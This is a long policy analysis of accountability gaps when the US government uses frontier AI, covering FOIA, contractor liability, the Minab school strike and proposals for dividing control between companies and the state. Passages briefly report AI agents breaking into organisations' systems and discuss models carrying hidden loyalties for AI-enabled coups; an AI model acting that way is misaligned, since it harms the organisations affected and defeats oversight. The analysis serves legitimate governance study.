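Anyone can request a federal agency's records under the Freedom of Information Act, subject to nine exemptions. Exemption 1 covers properly classified information about defence or foreign policy. A judge can review the classification but will usually accept a plausible explanation from the agency.

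Exemption 4 covers trade secrets and confidential commercial information that an agency got from someone else. Agencies once had to show that releasing such information would probably cause substantial competitive harm. The Supreme Court dropped that test in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019). Information now qualifies if the company actually keeps it private, at least where the government promised to do the same. AI developers keep nearly everything about training private, so the exemption can cover much of what an outside safety researcher would want. A separate statute protects, for five years, proposals, business plans and technical information that companies submit in confidence for other transaction agreements.

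The act also covers only agency records. If a company keeps the logs and test results on its own computers and the agency never obtains them, nobody can request them under the act. The Intercept sued and got hundreds of pages about what AI companies promised the Pentagon, but a similar lawsuit would have much more trouble getting records of what the companies' models did on a classified network.

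Congress hears about prototype agreements mainly when they are expensive. When the Pentagon made its four AI awards in 2025, it had to notify the defence committees in advance only if a prototype project was expected to cost more than $500 million, including options. A senior procurement official had to give written approval for projects expected to cost between $100 million and $500 million. Each award had a ceiling of $200 million, so the Pentagon did not have to notify the committees, even though the four ceilings totalled $800 million. Cost is a poor trigger for notifying Congress about AI, because a company can supply an important model for almost nothing.

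Some other reporting duties depend on how the AI is used. The Pentagon must tell the defence committees within 30 days if it changes Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomous weapons, and must report every year until 2029 on the lethal autonomous weapons it approves and deploys. But a model that ranks targets for an officer to approve probably isn't an autonomous weapon, so the Pentagon could use one widely without mentioning it in those reports. Senator Warren asked in July how the Pentagon checks the accuracy of AI-generated targeting information. She complained that its announcement of the classified agreements had offered only the number of users, prompts and agents as evidence of success.

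### When someone can sue the company

The Constitution mostly restrains governments. Someone who claims that an AI company violated their constitutional rights must therefore show that the company was a state actor, meaning that the law treats its conduct as the government's. Courts accept this in a few situations:

- The company performs a function that traditionally only governments performed.
- The government compelled the company to do the particular thing.
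- The government and the company acted jointly.

Neither public funding nor a minority government shareholding is enough to make a company a state actor. In *Rendell-Baker v. Kohn* (1982), the Supreme Court held that a private school was not a state actor when it dismissed staff, although nearly all its money came from public sources. In 1995, the Court treated the railway company Amtrak as part of the government because the government had created it by law for public purposes and kept permanent power to appoint most of its directors. The government's one-tenth stake in Intel, which comes without a board seat, falls far short of those conditions.

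A company engineer who helped officials search Americans' messages would have a harder time denying joint action. But the Supreme Court ruled in 2001 that people can't sue private companies working for the federal government for damages directly under the Constitution. A judge might order the search to stop, but the victim would usually have to seek damages under a statute or under state negligence or product liability law, where the contractor may have a special defence.

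One such defence comes from *Yearsley v. W. A. Ross Construction* (1940). A contractor built dikes on the Missouri River as the government had directed, and the work washed away almost 100 acres of a family's land. The contractor was not liable because the government had validly authorised the work and the contractor had stayed within that authorisation.

In February 2026 the Supreme Court limited the protection that *Yearsley* gives contractors. GEO Group, which runs an immigration detention centre in Colorado, had required detainees to clean common areas without pay, with up to 72 hours in solitary confinement for those who refused. GEO argued that *Yearsley* made it immune from being sued. In *GEO Group v. Menocal* (opinion reproduced by FindLaw), the Court rejected this argument and treated *Yearsley* as a defence to liability. A contractor that loses on that defence before trial therefore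 cannot appeal until after the trial, which gives the other side more time and more bargaining power.

The ruling also matters for lawful-use clauses. *Yearsley* gives no protection when the government's authorisation was illegal, so a company that lets government lawyers decide what is lawful could lose the defence if a court later disagrees with them. The company would still argue that it only supplied a product and did not carry out the illegal act.

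*Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988) deals with products. A Marine pilot drowned after a helicopter crash, and his father blamed an escape hatch that opened outward, as the contract required. A supplier can defeat such a claim if the government approved precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the supplier warned the government about the dangers. The defence generally fails for a stock model, or where the specifications did not mention the alleged defect. The Court gave the example of an air conditioner for which the government specifies the cooling capacity but leaves the construction to the manufacturer.

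An ordinary commercial chatbot looks a lot like the air conditioner. A model tuned for the Pentagon is closer to the helicopter, but only if officials specified the feature that caused the harm. "Minimal refusal rates", the phrase in OpenAI's disputed draft, would probably be too vague, because it leaves the company to work out which refusals to remove. The requirement to warn also gives developers a legal reason to write the risk forecasts that the Pentagon asks for, since a forecast that mentioned the danger could later help them in court.

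In *Hencely v. Fluor Corp* (April 2026), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled six to three that an injured soldier could continue his suit against a military contractor, because the military had neither ordered nor authorised the conduct he complained about. In 2016, a Taliban operative who worked for a Fluor subcontractor at Bagram Airfield in Afghanistan blew himself up there. Winston Hencely, a 20-year-old soldier, confronted him and suffered a fractured skull and brain injuries. The Army found Fluor primarily responsible because it had failed to supervise the man as its contract required.

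Justice Samuel Alito objected in dissent that Fluor would defend itself by blaming the Army's decision to admit a former Taliban member to the base. Lawyers might then question commanders about wartime policy in front of a jury. That is a serious drawback, but Alito's approach would have left Hencely unable to sue either the government or the contractor. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Says Negligence Suits Against Military Contractor* (2026) notes that Congress could restore the wider protection or narrow it further, and that it has already protected contractors in atomic weapons testing by statute. Bloomberg Law's *Battlefield Contractors Confront Risks After High Court Ruling* (2026) predicts that defence contractors will reconsider their risks and prices. AI companies may ask the government to promise to cover their losses, as it did for DuPont at Hanford.

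A plaintiff who gets past these defences still needs evidence, and the government can withhold it under the state secrets privilege. The Supreme Court recognised the privilege in 1953, in a case brought by the widows of three civilians killed in a military plane crash. A court must exclude evidence if there is a reasonable danger that it would expose military secrets, however badly the plaintiff needs it.

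The state secrets privilege can end a case against a private company too. Five men sued Jeppesen Dataplan, a Boeing subsidiary, alleging that it had planned flights on which the CIA took them to be tortured. The government intervened, and in 2010 a federal appeals court dismissed the suit before trial, by six votes to five, because continuing it might reveal state secrets. Only the government can claim the privilege, so a company can't rely on it. The government could also use it to withhold documents that would clear the company.

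### Work that only officials may do

An inherently governmental function is one so closely tied to the public interest that federal employees must perform it. Government guidance from 2011 lists commanding troops, directing intelligence operations, setting policy and awarding contracts as examples. A function usually qualifies when the person performing it has discretion to commit the government to a course of action. Contractors may advise and do technical work, but officials must keep real control, and the guidance calls for closer supervision when a contractor's work comes near the official decision.

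Tuning a targeting model will mostly count as technical work, but some choices are harder to classify. Suppose a model sends a proposed target for extra review if it estimates at least a 5 percent chance that civilians use the site. Raising the threshold to 20 percent would make the system faster and send fewer sites for review. If an officer who understands the effect chooses the number, the engineer is only carrying out an order. If the engineer chooses it to speed up the software, a private employee has made part of a decision about the use of force, even though an officer still approves every strike.

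Officials must decide whether to buy or exclude a model, but a contractor that sells a competing model may run the tests and report the scores. Ordinary procurement rules require safeguards for objectivity when a company evaluates a competitor's products for the government, but those rules do not automatically apply to other transaction agreements. Commerce acted against Fable 5 after a report by researchers at Amazon, which sells its own models. Commerce made the decision, so it did not hand a government function to Amazon. But an official who can't test such a report independently has less control over the decision than their formal authority suggests.

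The limits on delegation are hard to enforce from outside an agency. Agencies classify their own functions, and a person harmed by a decision usually can't sue just because a contractor did an official's job. Congress can object, but in the dispute over the Air Force's missile programme a House committee accepted that outsiders could do the oversight.

### Persuasion and coercion

Officials may criticise companies and urge them to act, but they may not threaten a company to make it suppress or punish someone else's speech. In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the National Rifle Association, a gun-rights group, accused Maria Vullo, New York's financial regulator, of doing this. It alleged that she had told executives at the insurance market Lloyd's that she would go easy on unrelated violations if they stopped working with gun groups. The Supreme Court agreed unanimously that this would violate the First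 Amendment if the NRA could prove it.

Judges consider the official's words and tone, the official's power over the company, whether the company took the message as a threat, and whether the official mentioned consequences. The NRA won on the principle but got no money from Vullo. In 2025 an appeals court held that she had qualified immunity because the law had not been clear enough when she acted.

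Hegseth's announcement that military contractors must stop dealing with Anthropic is the closest match among the AI cases, because he used his power over other companies against one that had publicly criticised the Pentagon. The request that OpenAI delay GPT-5.6 fits less well, because officials seem to have worried about what the model could do, and courts have not settled how far releasing a model counts as speech. Still, OpenAI had good reason to take the request as a threat, since Commerce had forced a rival's product offline two weeks earlier.

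Intel's board papers record the clearest threat, but the government made it to get shares, and *Vullo* would not help a company that gives up property under pressure. Such a company would need another argument, for example that the government attached an unlawful condition to a grant. It would also have to be willing to sue an agency it still needs, which may be why Intel's account came out through a shareholder's lawsuit.

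### What people inside the company can know

Directors are supposed to supervise a company's managers, but most may be unable to see its classified work. The rules for cleared companies require certain senior people to hold clearances, and let the company formally exclude other directors from classified information. The excluded directors can still ask how many engineers work on military projects, what the contract allows and how much it pays, but not which target a model helped to choose.

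Under Delaware law, which governs many large American companies, directors must make a good-faith effort to set up a system that alerts them to serious legal risks. Shareholders can sue if directors made no such effort or ignored clear warnings, though these cases are hard to win. Shareholders can also inspect some company records for a proper purpose. Securities rules keep classified information out of public filings, so when Anthropic lists its shares, investors will learn much more about its military revenue than about how the military uses Claude.

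Employees can refuse an assignment, resign or organise a protest letter, as Google's staff did. An engineer with a clearance may know much more than those who sign, but could go to prison for telling a journalist what they know. Federal law protects employees of defence contractors who report certain kinds of wrongdoing to an inspector general, a member of Congress or a few other authorities. The law refers to contractors and grantees, so a company might argue that it doesn't apply to work done under an "other transaction" agreement.

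Protected reports include those about violations of law, gross mismanagement and dangers to public safety. A lawful-use clause narrows what an engineer can report as a violation, because breaking the company's ordinary usage policy no longer breaches the contract. California's 2025 law on frontier AI protects employees who report catastrophic risks, but its definition of those risks excludes lawful federal government activity.

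### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, two Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern city of Minab. NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School* reports that more than 150 people died, including at least 123 children. A lawyer for the families told a Tehran court that 168 people had died.

The Pentagon has not published its inquiry. Much of the public account comes from Bloomberg, which interviewed more than two dozen current and former US officials who did not want to be named. According to NDTV and to Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*, they described a series of failures:

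1. The school stood on land that had once belonged to a military compound, and the main US targeting database still listed it as a Revolutionary Guard facility.
2. Walls and entrances separated it from the base by 2017, and a commercial satellite image from 2018 showed a football pitch and playground markings.
3. Analysts noticed the changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main database.
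4. In February 2026 the administration ordered an enormous air assault. With the help of Palantir's Maven system, staff compressed work on target lists that used to take hours into minutes.
5. Some staff at US Central Command expected Maven to catch outdated intelligence.
6. Nobody from the Pentagon's civilian-harm teams, which had lost staff, reviewed the site.

The New York Times reported that officials had used seven-year-old imagery that did not show the school, but images from about 2019 should have shown the walls and the playground.

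Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* reports that Palantir denied responsibility for the data or for spotting flaws in the intelligence, and said there was no sign that its software had failed. Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, who is also a part-time Army lieutenant colonel, said "the Bloomberg reporting is wrong" and human error was the likely cause, according to Asianet Newsable's *PLTR Stock At Record High*. He added that people should wait for the final investigation.

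Human error and overreliance on software are compatible explanations, because an officer who assumes that a program has checked the age of a record has made a human error. Sankar also said that one person can now do in four hours what once took 50 people two weeks. At 40 hours a week, that replaces 4,000 hours of work with four. The new process may be more consistent, but far fewer people have a chance to notice details such as a playground.

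**Little is known about Claude's involvement.** It was part of Maven at the time, and Maven helped produce the target lists. In June, Dario Amodei said he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s CEO says he doesn’t know if Claude was used* (2026) reports that he also thought such a use would not have violated Anthropic's policies, because a human makes the final decision. So the two limits over which Anthropic had just lost its Pentagon business would not have kept Claude out of this strike, even if the Pentagon had accepted them.

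It is not known whether Claude processed the record for this site, what it produced if it did, or whether anyone acted on the result. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* points out that the reporting does not establish that an AI system independently decided to attack the school. The database entry had been wrong for years before Claude was added to Maven, so the school might have ended up on the list without any AI.

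The Pentagon is in the best position to find out. It can compare Maven's records with the target list and interview the people who approved the list. Palantir may be able to help, depending on what the system stored and who can read it. Anthropic couldn't read the Pentagon's prompts. An inspector general or a congressional committee with the right clearances could ask for the records, and Congress could subpoena them. A member of the public could file a FOIA request, but Exemption 1 would probably allow the Pentagon to withhold the useful pages.

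Suing the US government over a military strike is hard. The main law that lets people sue it for negligence excludes claims arising from wartime combat and claims arising in a foreign country. American judges also avoid reviewing the military's choice of targets. In 2010 a federal appeals court dismissed a suit over a pharmaceutical factory in Sudan that US cruise missiles had destroyed in 1998, holding that courts could not review the decision to attack it. The Pentagon can offer payments to civilians it has harmed, but neither they nor their families have a right to payment.

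The families could try to sue Palantir or Anthropic under ordinary negligence or product law. After *Hencely*, neither company would be protected just because the strike happened in a war zone. A claim that amounted to a challenge to the military's choice of target would probably fail, so the families would have to identify a defect in the software that the Pentagon had not specified. A claim that Maven should have warned users about old records might qualify. They would then have to prove that the defect caused the strike, using evidence the government could withhold as a state secret. A claim against Anthropic would first have to show that Claude handled the record at all, which nobody can yet do.

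Iran has turned to other courts. In November a court in Tehran heard the families' claims against the US government, President Trump and Israel's leaders, according to *Tehran court opens hearing into Minab school bombing lawsuit against US* in Tehran Times, an Iranian outlet close to the state. The defendants did not appear. *Iran Launches Legal Action Against US Over Deadly Minab School Strike* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, reports an Iranian official's claim that Tehran has also begun proceedings in the United States and four European countries. As far as is publicly known, no independent source has confirmed those filings. Foreign courts usually treat states as immune from suits over what their armed forces do in war, so even a strong case might not be heard.

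The military can discipline the officers involved, and the Pentagon can change or cancel Palantir's contracts. A UN fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed a war crime, citing its failure to take feasible precautions to verify the target. The finding is not binding, and the White House dismissed it. As of early December, no official or company was publicly known to have been punished over the Minab strike. The Pentagon did remove Anthropic from its systems that year, but for unrelated reasons.

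Palantir has since added a feature to Maven that rechecks the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that the feature had already found some. The fix is useful, but it also suggests that someone could have built such a check before the war if the contract or an official had required it.

### Gaps or double checks?

Boston Global Forum's *AI Companies and the State* (2026), an advocacy piece, warns that companies with strategic AI could shape a country's security "without democratic accountability". It recommends that government contracts provide for audits, incident reports and enforceable remedies. It mainly addresses the danger of a company acting independently of the state, but Minab is evidence of a different danger, which arises when company and state work closely together. Some officers reportedly expected the software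 to notice a stale record, while Palantir says finding such problems was not its job. Both may have described their own duties honestly, but no one checked the school.

Defenders of hybrid structures can reply that a company brings in people who can refuse, which a government arsenal lacks because it has only one chain of command. Anthropic refused the lawful-use clause, and OpenAI says it rejected the language on minimal refusals. *Trump team livid about Dario Amodei's principled stand* (Gioino, 2026) reported that Anthropic had raised concerns about the use of Claude in the January raid in Venezuela. The government can also check the companies. Its testers examined Fable 5's safeguards before launch, and its regulator has subpoenaed two developers about safety incidents.

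This second check works only if the company can see what the government is doing, has a reason to object, and can withstand the consequences. All three are most likely while the contract is being negotiated. The company can read the terms, its reputation is at stake, and it can walk away, though Anthropic found that walking away could be expensive. Once a model is running on a classified network, the company may see almost nothing. It also has less reason to look, because what it finds could lose it a customer or help a plaintiff.

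A shared interest can also stop either side from exposing the other. Either the Pentagon or OpenAI could have settled the argument about refusals by releasing the signed contract, but neither had done so when The Intercept published its report. Outsiders uncovered much of what the public knows about these arrangements. A news site sued for the contracts, a shareholder's lawsuit brought out Intel's board papers, and reporters found officials willing to talk about Minab.

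An arsenal doesn't guarantee accountability either. Its staff can hide mistakes behind the same classification rules, and there is no outside company that could refuse an order. But when an arsenal's product fails, the government can't blame a supplier for the design, and it holds all the records. A hybrid structure includes a company that could object, but some of that clarity about who is responsible is lost. On the evidence so far, companies have had real influence over the terms on which governments get AI, but very little over how governments use it.

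## Proposals for a different division of labour

Companies decide how to build frontier models, governments decide how to use them, and each sees little of what the other does. Five proposals would change that. Four date from 2024, before the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic and the agent intrusions, so events have since tested some of their assumptions.

### A single project led by the state

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published *Situational Awareness*, an essay on where AI was heading. He predicted that the US government would be running some form of national AI project by 2027 or 2028. He thought that AI would by then be close to automating AI research, and that no startup could protect such a system from Chinese spies.

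He offered this mainly as a forecast, though he plainly favoured it. He expected developers to join a national effort more or less voluntarily, perhaps through defence contracts or a joint venture with the cloud providers, and did not expect the government to seize the companies. The core researchers would move to a secure site, under a chain of command headed by the president.

Aschenbrenner's best argument for government control is that somebody would have to command an AI system that could decide a war. He would rather it were an elected government, constrained by courts and a constitution, than a company's chief executive.

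The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, took up the idea in November 2024. It recommended a "Manhattan Project-like" programme to acquire artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly all mental work. It wanted to give AI and cloud companies multiyear contracts, so its version was closer to defence procurement than to a government arsenal. The order that launched the Genesis Mission also invoked the Manhattan Project, but it left frontier development with the companies.

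No such project was publicly known by early December 2026. The Cairo Review essay predicts a slower path, in which the government first demands information about models, then sets conditions on access and release, and then draws the companies into classified work. An outright takeover becomes a serious option only if those steps fail or a crisis occurs, such as a Chinese breakthrough or a large training run that officials learn about too late. The essay calls the earlier steps "soft nationalization" and argues that they are already under way. This account fits the events of 2026 better than Aschenbrenner's forecast, though his deadline has not passed.

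A single project could also provoke the attack it was meant to prevent. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued that China would not wait while the United States built a decisive weapon, and might sabotage the project. Aschenbrenner argues that China will race and steal in any case, so the United States needs a lead large enough to slow down when safety requires it.

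### One project or several

Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, has most directly examined the case for a single project. In *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson concluded that merging the Western projects would probably do more harm than good, though they were far from certain.

They accept that a merger would end the race between Western companies, which should leave more time for safety work. Its effect on the race with China is less clear, because a merged project would have more chips but might also frighten the Chinese government into moving faster. A merger could also either strengthen or weaken security. Spies would have fewer targets, but the merged project would be worth much more effort to infiltrate, and the government could help several companies protect themselves without merging them.

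Their deciding objection to a single project was that it would concentrate power by removing the checks that exist while several developers have similar systems. Each developer can detect and resist another's abuses, and a government can compare their advice.

Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Hadshar developed the argument in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). Anyone who wants to seize power has always needed many people to cooperate, and soldiers or officials can refuse. AI could make their cooperation unnecessary. The paper identifies three dangers:

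- AI systems that replace soldiers and officials could be loyal to the leader of an institution instead of to the law.
- Someone could build a hidden loyalty into a model, and it might survive when other organisations adopt that model.
- A small group could have sole access to systems that are far better than anyone else's at planning, persuasion or hacking.

A president, a general or a company executive could exploit any of these, so the paper recommends that military AI refuse illegal orders, that outsiders audit models for hidden loyalties, and that governments buy military systems from several suppliers.

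The D.C. Circuit's ruling against Anthropic complicates the recommendation on illegal orders, because the court treated trained refusals as "manipulation". The Pentagon could still ask for such refusals, but a developer that added them without being asked would be taking a risk.

The argument is strongest for AI that can do most of the work of an army or a ministry, which current models cannot do. A supporter of a single project could also reply that several companies provide little protection if one of them pulls far ahead. Davidson and his co-authors partly allow for this, as they want governments to centralise only if needed to reduce other risks, and to plan safeguards against a coup if they do.

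### An allied partnership with first call on chips

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes a project shared between the United States, its democratic allies and the large Western AI and chip companies. His model is the F-35 fighter. Lockheed Martin leads the work, and the partner countries get different levels of access according to what they contribute. (He admits that the programme is notorious for delays and overspending.)

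The partnership would grow in stages:

1. The governments agree on a pilot and promise to buy the next generation of AI chips before the manufacturers make them.
2. The partnership uses the chips to train a frontier model, testing it before, during and after training.
3. If that works, the partners decide whether to pay for the next generation, roughly every one to two years.
4. Chip companies sell their newest chips to the partnership first, and perhaps eventually only to the partnership. Private developers can join it or build smaller models.
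5. The partnership shares some information with rivals such as China, to reassure them that it has no secret training runs.

Nobody would ban private frontier development. Companies would simply be unable to get enough of the newest chips.

The allies have a good claim to a place because the United States cannot make these chips alone. The most important chipmaking machines come from the Dutch company ASML, and TSMC in Taiwan makes the most advanced chips. Belfield also argues that partners make misuse harder. A president who wanted to launch a surprise attack with a new AI system would have trouble hiding it from several governments and companies, so rivals would have less reason to fear such an attack.

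Belfield expects the United States to make the final decisions and only inform or consult its partners, who could object or leave. These are weak checks, because the computers would be on American soil under American guard, so an ally that left would lose the model while the United States kept it. Britain and Canada gave research and scientists to the Manhattan Project, and Belfield notes that the United States denied them access to the bomb after the war.

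Elsewhere in the same paper, Belfield describes chips that would start a large training run only after several parties had approved it cryptographically. He suggests this as a way to make smuggled chips useless, but it could also give allies a better check than consultation. If each ally held one of the keys, it could veto the training of new models, though not Washington's use of a finished one.

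The partnership might also replace about four frontier projects with one. Belfield replies that rising costs are concentrating the industry anyway, since a training run could cost $10 billion to $100 billion within a decade. That reply is weaker than it was in 2024, because at least four American companies were still financing their own frontier models in 2026.

### A defensive partnership

*Defense Against the AI Dark Arts* (2024) would leave development with the companies. Zelikow and Cuéllar wrote it with Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, and Jason Matheny, who heads the RAND Corporation. The four "see no prospect" that democratic governments can match the companies' money, staff and knowledge in the foreseeable future.

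Under some proposals, companies would help governments work out what an enemy could do with the most advanced AI. Testing existing products would not be enough, because a hostile state might build a model unlike anything on sale. The only way to prepare may be to build a similar model under tight security, much as vaccine researchers handle dangerous viruses. Governments would supply classified data, and companies would supply engineers and computing power.

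The essay lists what each side might bring to the bargain:

| What companies might have to do | What governments might offer |
|---|---|
| Set aside staff and computing power for security work | Long-term contracts that depend less on yearly budgets |
| Meet standards for safety and for protecting models | Protection from some lawsuits, and help with vetting and counterintelligence |
| Serve other companies and countries on agreed terms | Faster building permits, electricity and access to chips |
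| Accept limits on expanding into neighbouring markets | Visas for foreign staff and access to government data |

Zelikow and his co-authors warn against relying too much on nationalisation or "blunt coercion", but they keep coercion as an option. They argue that the Defense Production Act lets the president make companies take part, and even claim the output of a chip company such as Nvidia. Belfield reads the same law more modestly, as a way to give government orders priority, which is a well-established power. The clause that Zelikow and colleagues cite for compulsory participation allows the president to "make provision" for moving commercial technology into defence, which seems more like a power to fund such work than to compel it.

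The obvious weakness is that the government would assess dangers with help from the companies that create them. The proposal therefore calls for governments to build enough expertise to reach their own conclusions, through the civilian AI institutes in Britain and the United States. Britain has built much more of this expertise than the United States.

Zelikow and colleagues also expressly set aside how the American military should use AI, the question that divided Anthropic and the Pentagon. The partnership they propose could help the government prepare for an enemy's AI without restraining how it uses its own.

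### Public AI with utility-style rules

In *The National Security Case for Public AI*, Sitaraman and Pascal worry most about the government's dependence on a few companies. They cite Elon Musk, who acknowledged withholding his company's satellite service from a Ukrainian attack. They argue that one person should not be able to undermine government policy in a major conflict, and that a supplier with no competitors can raise its prices.

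The government would therefore own data centres, hire its own AI specialists and train its own models. These would exist alongside the private industry, which would face rules that American law developed for railways and telephone networks:

- **Separation.** A company that controls one layer of the industry, such as chips or cloud computing, could not use it to dominate another. Railways were once barred from owning the coal companies whose coal they carried.
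- **Equal treatment.** Chip makers, cloud providers and model developers would have to serve all customers on neutral terms.
- **Limits on foreign ownership**, where a company's work affects national security.

The paper argues that existing public programmes fall short of this. The National AI Research Resource, a pilot that gives researchers computing power, depends on contributions from the companies. A Defense Department platform for building AI models ran on a private cloud, and a contractor operated it.

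Critics say the government is too slow and poor to compete, and that regulation would let China take the lead. Sitaraman and Pascal reply that public systems would supplement private ones and could pursue unprofitable work, such as safety research. They add that officials who can build a model are better at judging a contractor's. To show that regulated companies can still innovate, they cite Bell Labs, a famous source of American inventions that belonged to a heavily regulated telephone monopoly.

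They also cite the Manhattan Project and Operation Warp Speed, the Covid vaccine programme, as evidence that the government can innovate quickly. These examples show what public money and direction can achieve. They are weaker evidence that government staff can do the work themselves, because DuPont designed, built and ran the Manhattan Project's plutonium plant at Hanford, and private drug companies developed the vaccines.

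The equal-treatment rule would require a developer to serve every customer neutrally, so the developer might lose the right to turn down the Pentagon. It could perhaps keep a limit that applied to all its customers, such as a ban on mass surveillance, but the government would have a new argument against any restriction that applied only to military use.

Publicly run AI would give a dangerous capability to a government that has misused such capabilities before. The proposal acknowledges this, citing the surveillance of civil rights leaders and the bulk collection of data, and calls for strict privacy rules and independent oversight. But it would also have officials handle the most dangerous systems in classified facilities, where the oversight it relies on is hardest to carry out.

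### Private companies under binding law

Under the last approach, which has no single author, companies would keep building frontier models. Statutes would limit what the government may do with them, and developers would sign security agreements that officials could enforce.

Limits on government use set by law would apply to every agency, whichever company's model it bought. Congress could, for example, require a warrant before an agency uses AI to search commercially purchased data about Americans, or require a human decision before a weapon attacks a person. Suppliers would no longer have to negotiate such limits, and the Pentagon could not escape them by changing suppliers.

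Homeland Security News Wire reprinted a criticism of the accord by Connor Martin, a former CFIUS official. He argues that a pledge won't slow developers down until a safety failure costs them more than they can earn by racing ahead. An enforceable AI agreement would have to be a condition of something developers need, like the agreements CFIUS makes with foreign investors.

Belfield suggests controlling access to advanced chips so that only companies that accepted oversight could gather enough of them for a frontier training run. At first, a company would notify the government of a planned run and submit a risk assessment. Later, officials might have to approve the run and then the model's release. They could check for hidden runs by sending a cryptographic challenge to randomly chosen chips. A chip that failed to respond in time might be in use for an undeclared run. The check would not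 show the auditor the content of the company's work.

A usable agreement would also need precise duties. For example, it might require a developer to notify an organisation within 72 hours of learning that one of the developer's agents had broken into that organisation's systems. Under such a clause, a regulator could have fined OpenAI for its delay in reporting the Medicare intrusion.

This approach could make both the company and the state answer to an outside party. Amodei has asked for part of it. Nautilus' *“Morally Binding” AI Safety Pledge Mocked* reports that he wants the law to require transparency, outside audits and permanent evaluators inside all American frontier AI companies.

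The main objection is that AI changes faster than legislation. Congress could partly address this by writing the duties into law and letting a regulator update the technical thresholds. Secrecy is harder to deal with, as the NSA's bulk collection of phone records showed. A limit on military AI would need regular reports to Congress and an inspector with access to the records. Otherwise, officials might break the limit without anyone finding out.

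Some critics would rather rely on existing liability law than write new rules. On the day of the White House accord, a legal non-profit in California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, according to Nautilus. That suit may test how far existing law applies, but a court can act only after harm has occurred.

### The proposals compared

The entries below are judgements about designs that nobody has fully tried.

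| Proposal | Security against theft | Speed | Concentration of power | Who could stop a misuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single state project | Potentially the best, with one very valuable target | Slow to start, then fast if it pools the chips | Highest, in the executive branch | Congress, courts, staff who refuse |
| Allied partnership | Good, but more countries to vet | Slowest to start | High, mainly in Washington | Congress and courts; allies only by objecting or leaving |
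| Defensive partnership | Better than companies manage alone | Little delay | In a few companies close to the state | Officials can stop a company; little new restraint on officials |
| Public AI | Depends on the public laboratories | Years to build; private work continues | Lower among companies, higher in the state | Congress and courts for public systems; regulators for companies |
| Binding law | As good as the standards and inspections | Some delay for each model | Spread over several companies | Regulators, courts, inspectors general |

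Belfield made a similar comparison of private, national and allied projects, ranking them from first to third on seven properties. The allied project came first on five, second on security and last on feasibility. If all seven count equally, the allied project's ranks add up to 10 and the private and national projects' to 16 each, with lower totals being better. But feasibility probably deserves more weight, since a project that never starts can't be safe or legitimate.

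Security is the best argument for a larger role for the state. RAND researchers have defined five levels of protection for AI models, and Belfield wrote in 2024 that no company had reached the third, which should stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees. The top two are meant to stop attacks by states. Reaching them could require staff to work in windowless rooms without personal phones and undergo intrusive vetting that would rule out many foreign researchers. Companies are unlikely to accept these measures unless their competitors must do the same.

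None of that requires a merger, because a law could impose the same standards on several companies. The experts consulted by Gekker and colleagues ranked a national strategy to deter theft and sabotage first among security priorities and joint public-private investment sixth. Either measure could protect companies that remained separate.

### Where the authors disagree

The proposals differ on whether the state or the company is more dangerous. Aschenbrenner, Sitaraman and Pascal trust elected government more than executives, while the Forethought researchers distrust anyone who has sole control. Events in 2026 gave both sides evidence. Companies lost control of their own agents, and the government tried to cut a company off from much of its business in ways that one court found unlawful. Moving all control to the state would deal with the loss of control over agents only if officials supervised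 them better than the companies did. It would also make that kind of government abuse easier, because a merged project has no independent supplier that can refuse and sue.

Aschenbrenner accepts heavy secrecy as necessary to keep AI models from China. Belfield also wants strict security, but notes that Cold War secrecy helped create false alarms, such as the supposed American shortage of bombers and missiles. Fewer people could check the claims, and the panic encouraged an arms race. He suggests protecting whistleblowers, encouraging internal debate, and giving Congress and the courts oversight.

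A government could keep a model's weights secret while publishing the rules for who may use it. But officials probably would not limit secrecy to the weights, since the White House has published none of its review framework.

Aschenbrenner thought the decisive years in the rivalry with China would come before 2030, which would leave a slow Congress little time to legislate. Belfield expects the institutions he proposes to take years or decades. Whether the rivalry leaves enough time depends partly on the law in question. Compulsory approval of each training run could delay American developers, but a law against mass surveillance of Americans would not delay training, so competition with China is a poor reason to put it off.

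Congress has legislated quickly despite rivalry before, creating the Atomic Energy Commission within a year of Hiroshima. The US and China could also agree on limits. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* reports that they have restarted talks on AI risk. It cites a former Biden official, Chris McGuire, who would seek some constraints on China's AI development in return for modest ones on American capabilities. Such an agreement would reduce the competitive disadvantage of domestic rules, but it would need a way to check that both sides complied.

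Relying on executive power also carries a risk. The Cairo Review argues that each unpredictable intervention in Washington makes openly published models, many of them Chinese, more attractive to foreign customers. If that is right, a clear statute could help American companies compete, because customers would know when the government might withdraw a product.

### The bills before Congress

The June order ruled out what Just Security's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* calls an "FDA for AI", an agency that must approve each model as the Food and Drug Administration approves medicines. But an executive order cannot stop Congress from creating such an agency. After Trump signed the order, the Republican senator Ted Cruz said, "Now, it's Congress's turn." The blog post *Trump signs executive order for AI testing prior to frontier* quotes him as adding that Congress must address catastrophic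 risk without giving ground to China or restricting free expression.

Several measures were in circulation in late 2026, and none is publicly known to have become law by early December.

| Measure | What it would do | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Turn many of the White House accord's ideas into law | Under consideration |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (Hawley and Blumenthal) | Make developers put advanced models through an Energy Department testing programme before release, with daily fines | Introduced September 2025 |
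| AI Guardrails Act (Slotkin) | Restrict the Pentagon's use of AI for killing without human authorisation, domestic mass surveillance and nuclear launch | Introduced March 2026 |
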